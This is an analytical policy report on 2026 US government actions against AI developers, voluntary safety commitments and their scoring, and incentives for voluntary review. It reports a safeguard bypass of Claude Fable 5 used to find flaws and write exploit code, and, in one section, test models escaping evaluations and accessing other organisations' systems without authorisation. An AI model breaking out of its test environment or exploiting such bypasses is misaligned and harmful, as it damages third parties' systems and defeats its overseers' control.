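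Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the first statute. She found the claim of a security threat hard to reconcile with the department's conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael had written to Anthropic in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". MeriTalk reports that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

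Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The two courts may have had different risks in mind, since a company that cannot alter a deployed model could still train the next one to refuse certain military tasks.

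For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling covers the wider measures: the order to all federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

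The financial evidence in the California case shows why such a designation worries companies. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if reinstated, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its own agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the loss would come from other companies that wanted to keep their military contracts. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order that wider boycott, so a similar threat should carry less weight in future. But CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling broadens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

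This dispute shows that the administration will use its purchasing power to punish a developer, and will extend the punishment well beyond the contract in question. It is poor evidence that the government punishes companies for declining model reviews, because it concerned what a customer could do with a product it had already bought, and Anthropic was cooperating with government testers the whole time. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, even started using Mythos in April.

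### The June export-control directive

Until June 2026, US export controls on AI mostly covered chips and other computing hardware. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the action against Anthropic as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against cyber misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

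Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

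The letter cited national security authorities without details, so the fullest account of the reasons for it is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

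Officials had a reasonable case for acting fast. Fable 5 was in effect Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, so a general method of getting past them would have given the public the hacking skills that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. Officials could not be sure at first how general the method was. Delay was also risky, because attackers who found flaws with the model's help would still know about them after losing access. Even Conner, in a sharply critical article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

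Anthropic published its objections the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Finally, it objected to the procedure. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and it said officials had given it only verbal evidence at that point.

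Anthropic later backed up the technical argument with tests. Three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the reported case gave attackers nothing new. The evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. Anthropic adds that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The results are less useful for judging what officials should have done on 12 June, before anyone had run the comparison.

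A rule based on nationality was also a poor fit for the concern, because a method of bypassing safeguards works for anyone who knows it. The directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. Such a person was stopped only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality.

### The legal basis and the terms of return

The Commerce Department acted under its export control powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence to export a particular product. These letters let officials impose a requirement on one company without first writing a general rule, and withdraw it just as easily, which makes the law less predictable. HSF Kramer discusses the directive as part of the bureau's growing use of these letters, although neither the firm nor Anthropic identifies the exact legal provision.

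It is unclear whether these powers cover Anthropic's service, because people who use Fable 5 through it receive the model's answers but not its weights, and a court might not treat that as an export. Anthropic negotiated instead of testing the question in court, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

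According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's own post does not call them conditions, but it lists four:

- early access for the government to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
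- prompt reports to the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
- work with officials and competitors on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These promises go further than the executive order. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capability, while Anthropic's promise extends to other areas of national security, and the order does not ask developers to supply computing power. Some of the promises continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the directive does not account for all of them. Still, Anthropic published the list on the day the controls ended, five weeks before the White House presented its voluntary framework. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

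### GPT-5.6 in the same weeks

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, the generation that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, before the White House asked it to start with a small group of partners. The limited preview began on 26 June, and Altman called it "bad news". OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, a weaker claim than Axios's description of government approval. On 8 July, the day before the wider release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light".

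General customers therefore waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 because of a request, and lost Fable 5 for about 18 days because of a binding order. The request would have looked different in May. By late June, the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's best model off the market in a single evening, and those controls were still in force when the GPT-5.6 preview began. Conner concludes that OpenAI must have taken note. This is likely, but OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway. It had promised early access before the directive, and good relations with a large customer were worth a short delay.

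### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. He says no single step created a licensing system, but together they amount to one. Some official language supports him. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

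In an ordinary licensing system, the law forbids an activity without permission, and an authority grants permission according to some standard. The rule applies to everyone who does that activity. The events of 2026 only partly match this description.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before release | No, the controls came three days after it | In practice, for the broad release | No |
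| Legal force | Binding | None | None |
| Models covered | Two models from one company | One company's new release | Closed, state-of-the-art models |
| Published standard | None | None | None |
| How it ended | Commerce lifted the controls | Officials gave a "green light" | Results not published |

GPT-5.6 fits best, because OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. The Fable 5 case looks more like a product recall, because Anthropic released the model without needing permission and the government stepped in afterwards. But lifting the controls required official approval, and a developer that has been through this may well ask for permission before its next release.

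The framework exempts open-weight models, but a government that licensed models because of their dangers would be unlikely to exempt the ones nobody can recall after release. Axios describes the framework as built around voluntary cooperation with developers and quotes policy adviser Joseph Hoefer saying it was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

A licence also protects its holder. A drug maker with an approved product knows what the regulator examined and can expect the approval to last unless new evidence appears. By contrast, Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch but still lost the model three days later. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary framework. The Fable 5 case only partly supports this conclusion, because it shows that taking part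 is risky too. Early cooperation may still help a company settle a dispute faster, but one case isn't enough to establish this.

Comparisons with drug approval also have a technical problem. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that a drug has a known formula that scientists can test, while a model's behavior depends on fine-tuning, how people use it and which other systems it connects to. An approval would therefore cover a particular version with particular safeguards, and a newly discovered jailbreak could put it in doubt the next day, which was the kind of problem at issue in the Fable 5 dispute.

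Conner's wider worry is that officials could abuse the arrangement, whether or not it is called "licensing". He imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuses the other, or that delays one company's release while letting a competitor in which the president has invested go ahead. No public evidence shows that officials have done either. He proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for something similar on 12 June.

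The binding pressure in June came from export controls, not the voluntary framework. The framework did not yet exist when the Commerce Department acted, and the executive order gave the department no new authority. Officials could send the same letter even if Trump revoked the order. If Congress removed the department's power to send it but kept the framework, a developer could refuse a review at much less risk, although it might still lose federal business. Four days after the directive, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, suggested that the directive might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI in practice. That seems right about the administration's methods, but it would be a mistake to judge the voluntary framework by results that a compulsory power produced.

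Officials learn from early access which models are worth restricting, and the possibility of restriction gives developers a reason to provide that access. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but there is too little evidence to conclude that every new frontier model now needs approval. The government has shown that it can stop or delay a release without having to say in advance when it will.

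Export controls may be less disruptive next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm guide, advises developers to consider checking their users' nationality. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect this information. A developer that could separate its users by nationality in time could obey a similar directive and keep its American customers. It would still lose its foreign customers and the help of its foreign staff, so a company that sells worldwide would have a strong reason to keep officials satisfied.

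## What companies have promised and how far they have kept it

Since 2023, AI companies have made public promises about how they will test, guard and release their models. Four sets of promises cover most of the leading developers: the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, the May 2024 commitments from the AI summit in Seoul, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, and the Paris Call of November 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all four.

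| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 in the end | 16 | 6 | 10 on the first day |
| Main promises | Test models, guard their weights, report risks publicly | Publish a safety framework, hold back a model whose risks are too high | Four layers of internal and external control | Disclose risks, support outside tests, be able to shut models down |
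| Deadlines | None | February 2025 for the frameworks | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Outside check | Outside testers for models | None required | An auditor the company hires | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None | None |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

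1. test models for dangers such as hacking and weapons, using both internal and outside testers;
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
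7. research the risks of AI to society;
8. use AI to address major problems such as disease and climate change.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that the promises were non-binding and covered only future models stronger than those already available. The July commitments applied to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a company's new best model if a competitor already had a stronger one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel them.

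Companies from further abroad signed the Seoul commitments. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among the 16 signatories. Each promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish an account of how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

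That is the only promise in the four sets that would clearly stop a model, but each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and whether its safeguards are good enough. An outsider who thinks a release is reckless can therefore criticise the company's judgement but will find it hard to show that the company broke its promise.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The Accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (The December list of deadlines names SpaceX in place of xAI, which it acquired in February 2026.) Mascellino describes its four layers:

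1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
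4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Large companies often arrange their financial controls in a similar way. The people who run a process, those who check it and those who audit it report separately, so that one careless or dishonest manager cannot hide a problem from the board. The design is sensible, but it depends on a standard to check against, and financial auditors use accounting rules that the company did not write. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor could then confirm that a company follows its controls without asking whether they are strict enough.

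Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) says the Accord leaves the policing to the companies. The signatories disagree about how much it settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The Accord's text allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

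The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the White House task force agreed on some, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
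| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

Most of these deadlines are for setting up a process. A company could meet all three December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract with an auditor and publishing a plan, before anyone had examined a model. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the reports in the third and fourth layers go to the board, not to the public. The dates are still an improvement on 2023, because in January a journalist will be able to ask six companies who their auditor is and compare the answers.

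### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The list of signatories has since changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and describes the declaration as still open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian text refers to an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list, although the promises themselves contain no new means of verification.

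*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors in Washington six weeks earlier, so they do not object to outside scrutiny in principle.

The strength of each promise depends on its wording. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise therefore covers models that a company never releases, which most government testing misses. The promise to support independent evaluation is weaker. Developers will provide this support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and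 arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators very little access today could argue that it already complies.

The commitment on incident reporting is weaker still. The signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They do promise to follow rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have set no such standards for frontier models.

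Signatories of the Call agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This may be the most useful promise, though it has attracted less attention. Companies now report different tests, run with different budgets and tools, so readers can rarely compare two models from their developers' own documents. A common format would make comparison easier even if no company changed its testing, but the Call sets no date for adopting one. It also contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it is too weak.

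### How researchers scored the 2023 promises

The Accord and the Paris Call are too new to judge, but enough time has passed to assess the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording taken directly from the White House document. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

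The researchers then looked for evidence on each indicator for each of the 16 companies, 480 pairs in all. They used only material the companies had released by 31 December 2024. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company by its flagship model. A company earned a point if a public document showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every pair separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

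The average score was 53%.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

(The paper's text gives Adobe 37%, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Five of the six Accord signatories appear in this table. The sixth, xAI, did not sign in 2023 and has no score. The five average 71%, well above the average for the whole group, so the companies that signed in 2026 were mostly those that had documented their earlier promises best.

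The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. This figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment. The automatic points raise low scores more than high ones. A company with 11 points out of 30 would have 7 out of 26 without the four content indicators, so its score would fall from 37% to 27%.

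The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points each out of three. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. Only 17% fits the other results, because the three leaders had six points in total and the remaining two companies must have had one each, which makes 8 out of a possible 48. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored second-lowest, at 34%. That is surprising, since a company that wants people to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward.

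Results for individual indicators also varied widely. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of danger the commitments name. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, so four of the 16 companies would now earn the point by the same standard.

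### What a missing point means

A company could fail an indicator either by breaking its promise or by keeping it without disclosing that it had. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. The 17% average is therefore good evidence that the public could not tell how well weights were protected, but only weak evidence that they were badly protected.

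Silence is harder to excuse under the sixth commitment, which was a promise to publish. OpenAI, the highest scorer, missed two of its seven points there because the researchers found no adequate report of its model's limitations or of the uses it was suited to. They may have overlooked a document, since companies often withdraw pages or make them hard to find. But a report that researchers cannot find after a deliberate search has not informed the public very well.

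Scoring also took a lot of judgement. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76%. If each awarded points at about the same rate as in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half the pairs by chance, so 76% is only moderate agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises. One commitment, for example, includes "protecting children", and Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The scoring was generous in such cases, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct conflicted with the commitment.

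The total score also does not weigh promises by importance. The three indicators on model weights make up a tenth of the total, while the seven on public reporting make up almost a quarter. Meta scored 67% with no points for protecting weights. A government worried about a foreign intelligence service stealing model weights should look at the separate results and largely ignore the ranking.

The scores don't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, scored higher than every other company. Early signatories had slightly longer to act, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.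 If so, the scores partly reflect how easy the promises were for each company to make.

Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who asked the first seven companies what they had done in the first year. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on testing and watermarking, and less on sharing information and public reporting. Her method relied on the companies' own accounts, but it could have revealed unpublished work that the later check would miss. The two checks broadly agree, which makes the overall picture more credible.

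### Late reports and revised frameworks

Single releases can be a sharper test than averages because their dates are public. Google made an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, available to users on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft safety framework in time for the Seoul deadline, but missed its own May deadline for the final version and did not finish it until August 2025.

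None of these cases is a clear breach. The 2023 commitments covered only models stronger than earlier ones, so OpenAI's reason may have been correct. But each time, the company decided whether an exception applied, and users had access to a new model before they could read about its safety tests, or without ever getting a full report. A late report can still help researchers, but not customers deciding whether to adopt the model on the day it is released.

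Companies can also change their promises. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise, arguing that a pause by one careful company would not help if others carried on. It promised regular public reports on risk. Google DeepMind made its framework stricter in September 2025 by extending it to models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

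There is a serious argument for these conditions, since the world may be no safer if a company stops alone and a less careful competitor takes its customers. But the Seoul promise was valuable because it was meant to hold even when keeping it was expensive. If every developer makes its restraint depend on the others, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their rules. The reports that Anthropic added are useful because they let outsiders see a risk, but they do not oblige anyone to stop.

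Some revision is unavoidable, because the companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone had seen models like today's. Loosening a rule just as it is about to apply is more suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case to watch. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, and released it in September 2026. The release is consistent with the 2025 text if OpenAI had by then specified such safeguards and met them, but OpenAI itself judges whether it did either.

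### Models that left their test environments

In 2026 three of the Accord's signatories disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino reports that Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from an evaluation and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents. The known cases at OpenAI include the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

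Infosecurity Magazine reported on 6 August that Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting an incident, and on 10 September it reported "yet another" from Anthropic. News coverage mostly gives the dates of the announcements, so it is hard to tell how quickly the companies told the people affected after discovering an incident. The timeline is clearer for the July incident at UK AISI, which told OpenAI six days after detecting the problem. Since a government body with its own security staff took that long to notify a partner, a delay of several days does not by itself suggest concealment.

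The companies did more than they had promised by going public. The 2023 commitments covered sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, but set no deadline and did not require companies to tell the public. These disclosures are some of the better evidence that developers will reveal embarrassing facts without a law requiring it. The companies may have acted partly out of self-interest, since a company whose model has entered someone else's system has to expect that the owner will notice and may go public first.

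The owner of an affected system can compare a company's account with its own records. Other outsiders can check very little. They can't tell whether a list of incidents is complete, because only the developer has the full records of its tests. They also can't rank companies by the number of incidents reported. Four cases at Anthropic could mean that its controls were worse than a competitor's, or that it searched its records more thoroughly. A company that searched less thoroughly would report fewer incidents and appear safer, so voluntary reporting can penalise the most diligent company.

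Incident reports also tend to leave out what the company knew beforehand. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the Accord was signed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's own disclosures had not revealed this. The Paris Call partly addresses this gap. In it, developers recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect their internal researchers, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The governments' promise is more useful, because an employee whose warning has been ignored needs somewhere outside the company to take it.

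These disclosures also led directly to the Accord's line about models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. The companies have promised to prevent further incidents and to report any that occur to their boards. But none of the Accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires companies to tell the public or the owner of an affected system.

### What the promises created

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to the spread of written policies on dangerous capabilities, which few developers had in 2023. After the Seoul summit it became normal for leading companies to publish such a framework, and California later required the largest developers to publish one. Lawmakers could draw on documents that companies had already written, and could see which parts of the early versions were vague. The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports on how to implement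 these frameworks, partly to help its members keep their promises.

In the 2023 commitments, companies promised external testing and information sharing with governments. The first US testing agreements came a year later, and five developers now have one. The commitments may not have caused these agreements, since both governments were setting up testing institutes anyway. But a company that had publicly promised outside testing would have found it awkward to refuse an institute's request.

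Later promises are also somewhat more precise. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what counts as success, fit the kind of company making them, and let the public verify the result, for instance through a report six months after signing. They found that a separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on sexual images made without consent, already met some of these recommendations. The Accord follows them better than the 2023 commitments did in two respects. Only companies at the centre of frontier AI signed it, so no signatory promised to protect model weights it did not have, and it has included dates since December. It does no better on public verification, which would have settled most of the doubts about the 2023 scores. The six companies could fix this without a new agreement by publishing their auditors' terms of reference and a summary of each audit.

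## Why companies join voluntary schemes and when such schemes work

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed up to all four main sets of AI promises, although the promises cost money to keep and carry no penalty for breach. Economists have studied similar behaviour in manufacturing, where more than a thousand firms joined a single US pollution programme in the 1990s. Their explanations apply fairly well to AI developers. Economists also have years of data on whether the manufacturers' promises changed anything, but there is no comparable data for AI yet.

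### Reasons to join and reasons to stay out

A company may have several reasons to join:

- It protects a reputation that the whole industry shares, since one company's accident can turn the public against all of them.
- It gets a say in the terms, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did when they commented on the draft of the August framework.
- It may persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act.
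- It may win customers, including the government.
- It may reduce its liability, because a company that followed accepted practice can argue after an accident that it was not negligent.
- It may burden its competitors, if the scheme becomes a standard that smaller firms struggle to meet.

*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) tested most of these motives on 325 manufacturers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had invited all of them to join its 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Firms that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, membership had cut a plant's chance of inspection by about a quarter and its chance of enforcement action by 44%, although the EPA had said it would treat members and non-members alike. Firms also joined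 more often in states with many members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which is consistent with wanting to forestall new laws. The study found no sign that firms joined to attract customers or limit their liability. If AI developers are similar, they may join voluntary schemes more to gain gentler treatment from officials than to attract customers.

The main drawback of joining is delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6, so a full 30-day review would have taken more than half of that interval, though the delay would have been shorter if engineers could prepare the launch during the review. A review also exposes trade secrets to more people, and a company that wants to surprise its rivals has a reason to hide its progress.

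Even a company that wants a voluntary scheme to succeed may prefer to let others take part. Jennifer Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining. Similarly, if AI developers that submit to review persuade Congress not to legislate, developers that skipped review avoid legislation too.

### A game with two developers

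A simple game shows how these incentives combine. Two developers each have a new model and must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to submit it for government review. The table shows one developer's profit in arbitrary units, using numbers invented for illustration. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival submits | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer submits | 12 | 5 |
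| Developer skips | 14 | 10 |

Both developers do better if both submit than if both skip, perhaps because customers trust the industry more. But a developer that skips alone launches first and takes sales from its rival. Each developer therefore does better by skipping, whatever its rival does: it gets 14 instead of 12 if the rival submits, and 10 instead of 5 if the rival skips. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 10 although both would prefer 12.

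Now suppose that skipping carries an expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. For example, a 10% chance of losing a contract worth 30 is an expected penalty of 3.

- Below 2, both developers still skip.
- Between 2 and 5, each does best to copy the other. With a penalty of 3, a lone skipper gets 11 instead of 12, so joint submission is stable. But if both skip, each gets 7, and a developer that switched to submitting would get only 5, so joint skipping is stable too.
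- Above 5, submitting is best whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 6, a skipper gets 8 against a submitter and 4 against another skipper, less than the 12 and 5 it would get by submitting.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on whether each developer trusts its rival to submit. With a penalty of 3, a developer should submit only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. With a penalty of 4, the threshold falls to one-third. A government that can't threaten a large penalty can therefore still encourage developers to submit by letting them see who else has. The unpublished August framework makes this difficult. The threat of a penalty also works when no penalty is imposed, so a lack of punishments does not show that a scheme puts no pressure on companies.

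The game leaves out repeated play, which can replace a penalty. Suppose the developers may face the same choice again with each new model, and each permanently stops submitting once it learns that the other has skipped. A developer that skips gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Submitting is then stable without a penalty if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If a developer can skip two rounds before the other finds out, the chance must be at least 71%.

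Reputation could also change the result, since submitting would be worth more if customers rewarded it. Adding more firms usually makes cooperation harder. Suppose a developer has five rivals, as each signatory of the White House Accord does, and every submitter's payoff falls to 5 if even one firm doesn't submit. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of submitting, the chance that all five will is only 59%. With a penalty of 3, that is too low to make submitting the better choice for the developer.

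### Published models of AI races

Most published models replace the penalty with the risk of an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which several firms decide how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of winning. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to the level of safety it chose. Each firm's safety cuts encourage its competitors to make their own.

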